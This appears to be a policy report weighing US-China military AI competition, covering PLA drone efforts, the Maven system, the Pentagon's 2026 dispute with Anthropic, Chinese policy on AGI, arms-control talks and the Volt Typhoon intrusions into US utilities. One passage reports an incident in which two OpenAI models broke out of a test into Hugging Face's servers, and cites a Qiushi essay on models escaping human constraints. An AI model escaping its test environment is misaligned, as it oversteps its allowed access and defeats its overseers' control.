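In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves, though people often use the word for any large group of drones. If the enemy shoots down the drone watching a road, another takes over without waiting for an operator. This requires reliable radio links, or software that can cope when jamming breaks them.

The PLA wants swarms. Besides the request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, Probasco and colleagues found requests for AI to pass data within mixed groups of unmanned vehicles and for sensors that could track an enemy's swarm. But the control system might only send each aircraft along a preset route. The researchers also left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, so their findings are a poor basis for estimating the PLA's progress with drones.

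All the public evidence, including the drone research that Reuters found, comes from requests, papers and parades. None of it shows a Chinese swarm finding and hitting moving targets while an enemy jams its radios.

American plans for swarms are also unfinished. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts together. It aims to have the command operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo dated November 30, 2026, which DefenseScoop reported in December. The memo only states an intention, so it deserves no more weight than a Chinese purchase request. It does suggest that Pentagon leaders think their current drone efforts are too divided.

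### What Chinese experts said was holding the PLA back

Chinese specialists have written frankly about the PLA's difficulties with AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the US military in developing AI and getting it to units.

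Some of the problems the writers described would be familiar in Washington, such as protecting networks from hackers and keeping communications working in a major war. Others seemed more specific to China, including how the PLA collected and managed data, the quality of its best sensors, and weak standards for testing new systems. Several writers feared that unreliable AI might fire on friendly troops, kill civilians or make a war worse. American commentators sometimes assume that the PLA has no such doubts.

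These articles are now mainly of historical interest, because they were finished before or around the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chinese models have improved enormously since. Better models wouldn't necessarily solve the problems with sensors, testing and data, though. For example, an army that has recorded few realistic battles can't get more of that data by downloading an open-weight model.

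Bresnick also warns that the writers may not have known the true situation. People affiliated with the PLA wrote only 20 of the 59 articles, and even they may have lacked access to secret projects or permission to discuss them. Censorship could have removed the harshest criticism. But engineers who want funding for sensors have a reason to criticize the existing ones.

### "Peace disease"

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a more recent study, *Peace Disease*, in November 2026. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) examined how well the PLA would fight with the equipment it has. They interviewed sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces.

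"Peace disease" is a phrase for the effects of a long peace on a military. China last fought a major war nearly 50 years ago, against Vietnam, and did relatively badly. The PLA tries to make up for its lack of combat experience with exercises, but many are scripted or too easy, according to *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). Chinese studies have themselves criticized some pilot training as "nanny-style". Officers have little reason to try anything difficult, because a single mistake can end their careers.

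Several of the weaknesses that Jones and colleagues describe bear directly on AI:

- The PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking targets that planners did not choose in advance. Observers told the researchers that China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.
- The PLA's submarines and its ability to find other countries' submarines remain weak, though it is working on both.
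- Each unit has a political commissar as well as a military commander. In combat the two could disagree, and the arrangement could slow decisions and discourage initiative.
- Corrupt officials have falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports.

The first two help explain the purchase requests. The PLA is asking for AI that finds moving ships and hidden submarines because it does both poorly. The requests are therefore as much evidence of Chinese weakness as of a Chinese threat, at least until there is some sign that the AI works.

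Software could make the other two problems better or worse. A decision-support system might help an inexperienced commander, but it wouldn't settle whether the commander or the commissar decides when they disagree. A program that predicts engine failures would make poor predictions if it were trained on fabricated maintenance records. Xi Jinping's purges were meant to reduce corruption, but they have also removed experienced officers and left commanders who depend more on orders from above.

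Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the PLA because most other studies concentrate on its strengths, so their study is not an overall assessment. They call China a formidable military challenge and say its military has improved in almost every area. They also say any military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a war against another major power. The United States has recently fought insurgents and smaller countries such as Iraq and Iran, and many of its ships and aircraft are decades old.

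Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, had already warned in August against making too much of such weaknesses. He notes that China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, built equipment for landing forces where there is no port, hardened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. According to Ma, China also has the world's largest navy, with more than 400 ships, about a third more than the United States. Missiles depend less on experienced crews than fighter squadrons do, and a large force can win despite poor training if it starts close enough to the battlefield. Like Roughead's figures on fighter aircraft, though, the strengths Shugart lists are mostly not evidence about AI.

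### Maven and the Pentagon's AI strategy

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of military AI in regular use. It began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in drone video and grew into a system for combining intelligence, tracking targets and planning strikes. The software company Palantir runs the main platform. US Central Command said in 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped it find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Use in combat is the strongest kind of evidence, although these targets belonged to militias that had little ability to jam satellites or attack American networks.

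Maven has spread quickly since. More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

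When one system replaces many, analysts no longer have to copy positions from one screen to another, but a single fault or break-in could affect far more people.

The Army is buying hardware for similar work, a vehicle-mounted station called TITAN that gathers data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors to help soldiers find distant targets. In September 2026 the Army placed $192 million of orders with Palantir and the weapons company Anduril and expected eight stations within 18 months, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). This shows only that the Army has a contract, and eight stations are few for the whole US Army.

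The January 2026 strategy was meant to speed up this sort of adoption. It set up seven lead projects, including one on swarms, and required the department to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports an official's claim that the department integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after it went on sale.

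A new model can be available on a military network without being built into the tools people use for work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, had more than 2 million users in one week in September 2026. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official with access to the platform reported getting as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't use GenAI.mil to build agents, connect other software to the models or use them in an email inbox.

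That is one anonymous person's estimate, and access seems to vary. In July, a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Another official was more enthusiastic and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Such a rule increases usage but may not improve the work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in 2026 tested how dependent the US military had become on a single AI company, Anthropic. The military had used Anthropic's Claude within Maven to analyze intelligence. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

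In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the later events from the appeals court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

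The Pentagon then gave contractors conflicting instructions. In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest contractors that they would risk all their Pentagon business unless their weapons and control software was free of Anthropic products by September 1. Within a month, the same contractors learned they could disregard the warning for now, according to ChinaTechNews.

The Pentagon kept removing Claude from its systems after that pause, which is sometimes cited as the end of the matter. Emil Michael told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had moved months earlier. In October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

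Two courts reached different conclusions about the supply chain label. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting on August 27. The judge held that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated ties with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). That case arose under a different law on security in government purchasing, and one of the three judges dissented.

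Officials say the change did no harm. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said on CBS that operations had not suffered. Neither man is neutral, since Michael was defending his own department's decision and Palantir depends on Pentagon contracts.

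If they are right, Maven's value comes mainly from its data connections and trained users, and its language model is replaceable. A lead of a few months in models would then matter little for this kind of work. The best available model may matter much more for hacking and network defense, since NSA officials defended their access to Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban.

The dispute also exposed a weakness unrelated to China, which was the Pentagon's reliance on one company's model. Michael admitted that this had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the quarrel, because any supplier can fall behind. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon nearly seven months, about as long as the larger estimates of China's lag in frontier models. The Pentagon had other American models to turn to, but a country with only one good supplier could have lost its whole lead in that time.

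### A contest of adoption

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks the military advantage in AI goes to the force that best turns the technology into useful equipment, training and tactics. The United States and China can both get capable models, and a method that one side discovers usually spreads to the other. He also points out that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defense budget, which is very little for what many people call an arms race.

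The usual reply is that budget share understates AI's effect. Software costs little to copy, so the Pentagon can give Maven to another thousand users for far less than the price of a new ship. Accountants may also record the AI in an aircraft or missile as part of the weapon rather than as AI. A cheap program can also change what expensive weapons accomplish. For example, eight TITAN stations could direct missiles worth much more than the stations.

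The reply is convincing about AI's effect, but it doesn't show that there is a race. A budget share indicates how much effort a country is putting into AI, and 1 percent suggests that the Pentagon still puts most of its effort into ships, aircraft, people and ammunition. An equivalent figure for China would be little better than a guess. Ma reports an official Chinese defense budget of about $277 billion for 2026, but the Pentagon estimated that actual spending in 2024 might have been up to 63 percent higher than announced.

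The evidence from both countries mostly supports Scharre. American officials complain about software they can't connect to their inboxes, and Chinese specialists have complained about data, testing and communications. Neither group's main problem is that its country's models aren't capable enough, although hacking is the clearest exception.

If adoption decides the contest, "matching China" is an odd description of what the United States needs to do. The Pentagon could give its staff better access to AI agents, avoid depending on one supplier and test its drones against heavy jamming without knowing anything about the PLA's progress. Supporters of a race can fairly answer that China still affects the timetable, since a reform that takes ten years would be too late if a war over Taiwan came in five. That is a reason to hurry with the systems that would matter in such a war, but it gives little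 support to a general race for the best model.

### Where each side appears ahead

The judgments below reflect the public evidence as of early December 2026. A "firm" judgment relies on direct evidence of use or reliable counts, while a "weak" one relies mainly on requests, plans or displays.

| Area | Who appears ahead | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support and targeting software | United States | More than 100,000 Maven users and some use in combat; Chinese requests and contracts | Fairly firm, though the PLA may have secret systems |
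| AI for everyday staff work | Probably the United States | GenAI.mil's user numbers; no comparable Chinese figure | Weak |
| Access to the best frontier models | United States, by months | Public tests of models | Firm, but of limited military value outside hacking |
| Drone swarms | Unclear | Chinese requests, research and parades; an American command due in October 2027 | Weak |
| Submarines and finding them | United States | Interviews by Jones and colleagues; the PLA's own requests | Fairly firm overall, weak on AI's part in it |
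| Quick trials of commercial AI | Unclear | Chinese deadlines of three to six months; one American model in service within four days | Weak |
| Recent combat experience | United States | The two countries' records since 1979 | Firm, but not against a major power |
| Number of warships that could carry AI systems | China | More than 400 ships, about a third more than the US fleet | Firm on numbers, not on quality |

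## Establishing what China is trying to achieve

The argument for racing assumes that China is racing too, and the evidence for that is stronger for some goals than for others. The Chinese government is clearly seeking military advantage over American forces in the western Pacific. It is also pushing hard to spread AI through the economy. There is much less evidence that it is trying to be first to AGI or superintelligence, although some Chinese companies want to build AGI.

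A Chinese cabinet policy and a magazine essay have very different authority, though foreign commentators often quote any Chinese text as what "China" thinks. The most useful documents are those that officials must carry out.

### Military advantage over the United States

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that included a short passage on using AI for military command, war-gaming and defense equipment. Ministries and provinces are supposed to act on such plans. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and of ways to counter them, in its recommendations for the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. Few Chinese documents have more authority than these recommendations, since the government drafts the five-year plan from them.

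American intelligence agencies are more specific about the purpose. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that China wanted a world-class military by the middle of the century. She said China was building forces that could deter the United States and its allies in the region and seize Taiwan if necessary.

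In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that Chinese leaders would rather gain Taiwan without fighting, have no fixed timetable and do not currently plan to invade in 2027. It also says Chinese officials know that a landing could easily fail. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), however, argues that the agencies understate China's Taiwan strategy.

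Defeating American forces near Taiwan is a smaller goal than surpassing them worldwide. The evidence that China has the smaller goal is strong, and it is enough to support the concerns of officers who worry about a war in the Pacific. The PLA's target date for the worldwide goal is around 2050, so that goal is weak evidence of how urgently China wants a lead in AI.

The two militaries are also only partly in an arms race, if that means each would slow down if the other did. According to the threat assessment, Beijing wants fewer American forces near its borders and believes Washington is trying to contain it. American restraint might ease those fears. But China would still want to be able to take Taiwan whatever software the Pentagon bought, and its navy would still need help finding submarines.

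### AI throughout the economy

China's economic goals are the best documented. In its AI Plus policy of August 2025, the State Council set targets for the use of AI in areas including science, industry, consumer services and government. It wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local officials can easily claim to have met such targets, and outsiders would have trouble checking. Still, the targets show that Beijing rewards officials for getting AI used rather than for inventing the most capable model.

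The party's 2025 recommendations call for China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. The phrase refers here to factories and services, though it sounds military. Similar language appears almost everywhere in Chinese economic policy, so American readers who treat every instance as evidence of an arms race will mistake economic goals for military ones.

*China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that part of Beijing's strategy is to promote inexpensive, open-weight models that are easy to offer to other countries, because it does not assume that the country with the most powerful model will dominate. Developers have trouble charging for open-weight models, so they need to keep training costs low. Osaji says the current five-year plan helps by giving the central government more control over where companies build data centers.

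In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), a commentary for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li (2026) writes that low prices and open weights threaten the profits of American companies that keep their models closed. The commentary is not binding.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives two reasons why Chinese developers compete on measures other than raw capability: the constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. If a chip shortage is the main reason, Chinese companies may turn to the most capable models as soon as they can get enough chips, but if government policy is the main reason, the difference from American companies could last much longer.

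Pursuing frontier AI and putting AI to wide use are also compatible strategies. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain it* that China is showing it can do both. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within about two months of the best American models, supports her view. An emphasis on adoption is therefore weak evidence that China has given up on the frontier.

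### "The global AI leader by 2030"

Supporters of a race often cite one sentence from the 2026 threat assessment, which says that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Some quote it as saying "most influential AI power", but Defense One (2026) attributes that phrase to the 2025 edition. The difference matters because China could become the most influential AI power by supplying cheap models to a hundred countries, even if American models remained better.

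The agencies don't say whether leadership means having the best models or the widest use. In the next sentence, they say China is using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to drive AI adoption at home and abroad. The section on AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, so it doesn't directly support the claim that China is racing to build them.

The agencies give no evidence or level of confidence for this judgment, which may partly restate the 2017 plan and its 2030 target, though they do have intercepted messages and human sources that academics lack. The plan's goal is also slightly ambiguous, because the Chinese word *zhuyao* can mean either "the main" center of AI innovation or "a major" one. The agencies' reading is reasonable, but the Chinese text also supports a weaker one.

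### Who is racing to AGI

The argument about lasting dominance depends on China pursuing AGI or superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who think a race would be extremely dangerous, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He calls the idea of a US-China race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. If he is right, an American slowdown would harm the country less than officials fear.

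*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling it plausible that the leader in AI could one day hold its advantage indefinitely. One can therefore agree with Aschenbrenner that AGI could bring lasting dominance and still doubt that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first.

Beijing's handling of American chips gives reason to doubt that it expects AGI to settle the rivalry within a few years. A government that expected this would want every good chip it could get. Yet after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials steered companies toward domestic suppliers. That makes sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants Huawei to grow, though officials may instead have been bargaining for better terms or distrusted the American chips.

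There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the party's Politburo, whose statements carry far more weight than any journal article, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo may have meant systems like ChatGPT, which had appeared only five months earlier.

Chinese companies are less ambiguous about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that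 Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but don't yet take superintelligence as seriously.

These statements show that Ó hÉigeartaigh's description is too narrow if he means that only American companies want AGI. They don't show that China has a national AGI program, and American companies have far more compute to pursue AGI. Some Chinese executives may also talk about AGI for the same reason American ones do, to attract investors and researchers.

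### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an unusually direct warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that AI might develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, and could even threaten human survival.

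The warning ends a passage on cross-border risks. Before it, Qing Yuan mentions fake recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and military software that could turn a mistake into a wider conflict. After the warning, Qing Yuan calls for red lines, laws, technical monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control.

*Qiushi* shows party officials which ideas they can safely discuss, but its essays are not orders. The China specialist Matt Sheehan calls the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others may read it as the journal's own view. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on November 27, so the editors evidently still stood by publishing it, but this did not make the essay government policy.

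An earlier commentary suggests how much the language had changed. In July, on the same website, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), prompted by an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhong Yan called loss of control a real risk, but attributed the idea of a threat to human survival to Elon Musk. Four months later, Qing Yuan made the point about human survival without attributing it to a foreigner.

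Both writers used almost the same sentence about laws, monitoring and human control, which suggests an agreed official line on those points. Xi Jinping had also included safety and control among his four main points in a July speech at the World AI Conference. His speeches carry much more authority than either article.

China's commitments on AI law are older and vaguer. The State Council's 2017 plan called for a first set of AI laws and a system for assessing safety by 2025. China has since adopted binding rules, including some on chatbots and recommendation algorithms. The party's recommendations for the current five-year plan again call for better laws on AI. In an interview by Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI had a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), the AI policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe says that China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety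 Governance Framework in September 2026 and that it names loss of control and malicious use as risks. Earlier versions were guidance without legal force.

None of this is a plan to slow down. Qing Yuan wants to leave companies room to experiment, and Zhong Yan says that people must never refuse to develop AI because of its risks. Chinese leaders who fear losing control could become more cautious about superintelligence, but they could also conclude, as some Americans have, that their own country should build it first.

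### Reasons to doubt the public record

Governments lie about military plans, and the Chinese Communist Party controls what *Qiushi* prints. A warning about AI risk might be sincere, or might be meant to make China look more responsible than the United States. Part of Qing Yuan's essay serves the second purpose, complaining about unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

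Budgets, purchases and the allocation of chips are harder to fake than essays. They confirm the military and economic goals but have not revealed a national AGI project. A secret project is possible, but it would need a great many chips and a great deal of electricity, and large data centers are visible in satellite images.

Supporters of a race also point out that PLA authors write openly about beating the United States. Fu Wanjuan, for example, hopes to open a "generational gap" with other armed forces. Zhou Li lists national defense among the areas where countries are competing for the commanding heights of AI. Such writing is strong evidence for the first goal, military advantage. We can learn little from it about AGI, because the PLA authors whom RAND studied wrote mostly about finding and striking targets.

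The most serious reply is that aims can change. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. China published its national AI plan 16 months later. If China's leaders became convinced that AGI would bring lasting dominance, they could change course at least as quickly, perhaps after reading American speeches about a new Manhattan Project.

China's chip supply would change more slowly than its policy, which should give the United States some warning. The Chinese government might take chips from several companies for one project, tell developers to stop publishing model weights, or start buying all the American chips it could. Alibaba has already kept Qwen4-Max closed, but one company's decision has ordinary commercial explanations. Several of these actions together would be much better evidence of a race to AGI than anything public in December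 2026.

### Whether China wants arms control only for its own advantage

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, say that China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control because it expects to gain from cheating and from a general slowdown. If they are right, China's warnings about AI are one of the ways it competes.

They rely largely on history, noting that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements during the Cold War. They also point out that Chinese state hackers used Claude for espionage in the same year that China proposed a world AI organization. That campaign is a reason to distrust Beijing, but it did not breach an AI treaty, because none existed.

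The threat assessment contains better evidence for their worry. American intelligence agencies judge that China probably has chemical and biological warfare capabilities that threaten US forces. China has joined the treaties that ban both, so if those capabilities include actual weapons, it is already violating those treaties. In their section on arms control, though, the agencies single out Russia for undermining agreements and do not mention China.

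China's conduct in talks does not show a strong preference for limits on military AI. At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It later proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that few existing systems would meet. One criterion, for example, was that nobody could stop the weapon once it started. In February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign a nonbinding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. China might have signed if it were eager to restrict its rival through treaties.

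This record does fit a milder version of the claim, in which China supports the limits that would disadvantage it least, without necessarily planning to break them. American intelligence agencies see self-interest in another area of arms control. They think Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, would make Washington more willing to attack in a crisis. They think this fear is likely leading China to emphasize arms control talks, especially on weapons in space.

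China also has not used the *Qiushi* essay to demand a general slowdown. Qing Yuan suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and opposes a single set of rules for every country. Cooperation on subjects like these would not give a lagging country time to catch up by slowing down OpenAI.

The US and Chinese governments agreed on September 26, 2026, to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By November the arrangements included an emergency communication channel, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted people to stay involved in military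 decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's own account of the meeting gives little more detail. It is too early to tell whether Beijing will keep such promises, because neither side has published terms precise enough to judge compliance.

Trump's reasoning is the reverse of what Dodge and Hochberg attribute to China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, on the same day in September as the agreement on a dialogue, he rejected "brakes" on AI and said he would rather not cooperate with China because the United States was ahead. Self-interest leads the country that is ahead to resist limits and the one that is behind to welcome them. An agreement that China wants out of self-interest isn't necessarily bad for the United States, since both countries can gain from avoiding the same accident.

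## Reading the reports of Chinese hackers inside US infrastructure

China wants to be able to take Taiwan by force if necessary, and US agencies believe some of its hackers are preparing for that war inside American utilities. News stories about "Chinese hackers in the power grid" cover very different cases, though. The intruder might have been able to open circuit breakers, or might only have read a billing clerk's email. Five questions help to tell such cases apart:

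1. Who attributes the intrusion to China, and on what evidence? Investigators who examined the victim's computers know far more than an official who read a summary. A Chinese internet address is weak evidence, since hackers can rent or hijack computers in any country.
2. What did the intruders reach? Was it only the office network, or also the operational technology that runs pumps and switches? Stealing documents about that technology falls somewhere in between.
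3. How long did they have access? Intruders who stay for months can learn a network well. But spies stay for a long time too, so duration alone doesn't reveal a purpose.
4. How did investigators infer the purpose? They almost never find written orders, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.
5. What harm followed? Officials and journalists often describe what intruders could have done, which may be far worse than what they did.

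### The February 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon

The main public source on Volt Typhoon is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*, an advisory from February 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the protection of civilian networks in the United States, issued it with the NSA, the FBI, other US agencies, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

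US investigators worked at organizations the hackers had broken into, so they knew firsthand what had happened there. They published much less about how they knew that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, so readers have to take that partly on trust. Some of the evidence comes from private companies. Microsoft published its own report on the group in May 2023, and the industrial security firm Dragos has investigated several of the break-ins. According to The Washington Times (2026), US intelligence agencies have linked the group to the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which would make it part of China's armed forces.

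The hackers had mostly reached office networks. Their victims were mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater, on the mainland and in territories such as Guam, the Pacific island from which American forces would operate in a war over Taiwan. Some were small organizations that provided essential services to larger ones or to important places.

In some cases the hackers had also tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational technology, and some of the passwords they had stolen would have let them into such systems. In one confirmed case they had moved into a control system and could have moved into a second. The agencies warned that such access could let the hackers disrupt energy and water controls, but did not report that the hackers had done so.

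The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, since about 2019. They returned to the same victims to collect new passwords. At one organization, they had probably copied the database of employee accounts from three servers over four years.

Canada's cyber center, one of the partner agencies, judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but expected any disruption there to hurt Canada too.

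### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon is hard to find because its hackers "live off the land", meaning they use tools and accounts that already belong to the victim. Ordinary security software looks for malicious programs, which these hackers rarely run once they are inside. They steal an administrator's password, log in as that person and use the administrator's own maintenance tools. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. They also selectively delete records of their activity.

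To catch such an intruder, someone has to notice unusual activity on an employee's account, such as a connection to a server the employee never uses. A large power company may have staff who watch for this, but a town water department usually doesn't. A clean virus scan is therefore poor evidence that a utility is safe, and any count of known victims is a minimum.

Politicians cite the reports of prepositioning as a reason to race with China in AI, but the hacking described in those reports does not require AI. CISA and its partners described hackers typing commands by hand, and cited industry researchers who had seen them adjust commands and try again. The oldest known access began about three years before ChatGPT appeared and about seven before the release of ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out an intrusion.

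### Why the agencies concluded that the aim was disruption

The agencies judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning itself so that it could disrupt physical services in a crisis or war. They argued mainly that spies would have gone after valuable secrets. Volt Typhoon instead chose water and power companies, took passwords and information about the networks, and then did very little except keep its access working. It also showed a persistent interest in reaching operational technology.

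High confidence means that analysts think their evidence is good, not that they are certain. Analysts had become more confident since May 2023, when Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents.

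A foreign army has little use for a water utility's network plan except to interfere with the water supply. Studying that plan could still be called spying, and Bamber and Shelley call Volt Typhoon a long-running espionage campaign even though they describe its aim as prepositioning, but this is mostly a disagreement about the label. A better objection is that armed forces prepare for many wars they never fight. The evidence supports the claim that China wants to be able to disrupt American services, but it is a much weaker guide to whether Chinese leaders would ever order the disruption.

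American officials also disagree about what the disruption would be for. Many think it would slow the movement of troops and supplies to the Pacific. In *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, a CBS News report, Tim Haugh, a retired general who led the NSA and US Cyber Command, said disruption at home would distract the country and tie up its resources. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, thought the aim was to deter the United States from joining a fight. If China mainly wants to slow the military, its hackers should concentrate on ports, railways and the power supply of bases, but they could cause distraction or fear by attacking almost any town.

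### The utility in Littleton, Massachusetts

Littleton's public utility supplies electricity and water to two towns with about 15,000 people between them. It owns no power plants or long-distance transmission lines. On the Friday before Thanksgiving week in 2023, an FBI agent called its general manager, Nick Lawler, told him that Volt Typhoon had broken into his network, and asked him to click on a link. Lawler thought the call was a scam, hung up and called the FBI's Boston office, where the same agent answered, as Lyons reported in The Register in March 2025. Federal officials arrived at the utility on Monday.

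The attribution to Chinese hackers is fairly strong. The FBI already had Littleton on a list of about 200 victims, and sensors that Dragos installed on the operational network in August 2023 had recorded communications with China that should not have been there. This traffic would prove little without the FBI's list and the hackers' familiar methods. Dragos also has a commercial interest in the story, which it tells in marketing material for its sensors.

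The hackers reached the utility's servers, but Lawler told The Register he would not say they had compromised anything related to the substation or its engineering. Dragos found the hackers moving around "close to the utility's OT" (operational technology) and says they were collecting data about it.

Sources disagree about why the hackers got no further. MITRE's *Dark Reading* summary credits the separation between the utility's office and control networks. But the American Public Power Association, the trade group for public utilities, describes a "flat" network, in which anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything. Dragos also lists the mixing of office and control traffic among the utility's problems. Both organizations worked directly with Littleton, so their description is probably more accurate. If so, the hackers may have gone no further because they weren't interested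 or hadn't finished, rather than because a barrier kept them out.

The hackers had been inside since February 2023, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025), a notice to water utilities. The usual figure for their stay is 300 days, but even counting from February 1, only about 290 days passed before the FBI called. The 300 days therefore probably include some of the time when investigators were watching. Federal officials asked Lawler to leave the security hole open so that they could study the hackers, and he uneasily agreed. The hackers were gone a week before Christmas.

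The hackers had come in through a flaw in a firewall, the device that filters traffic between a network and the internet. The manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, about two months before the break-in, but the outside company that managed Littleton's security still hadn't installed it in August 2023. The utility later fired that company.

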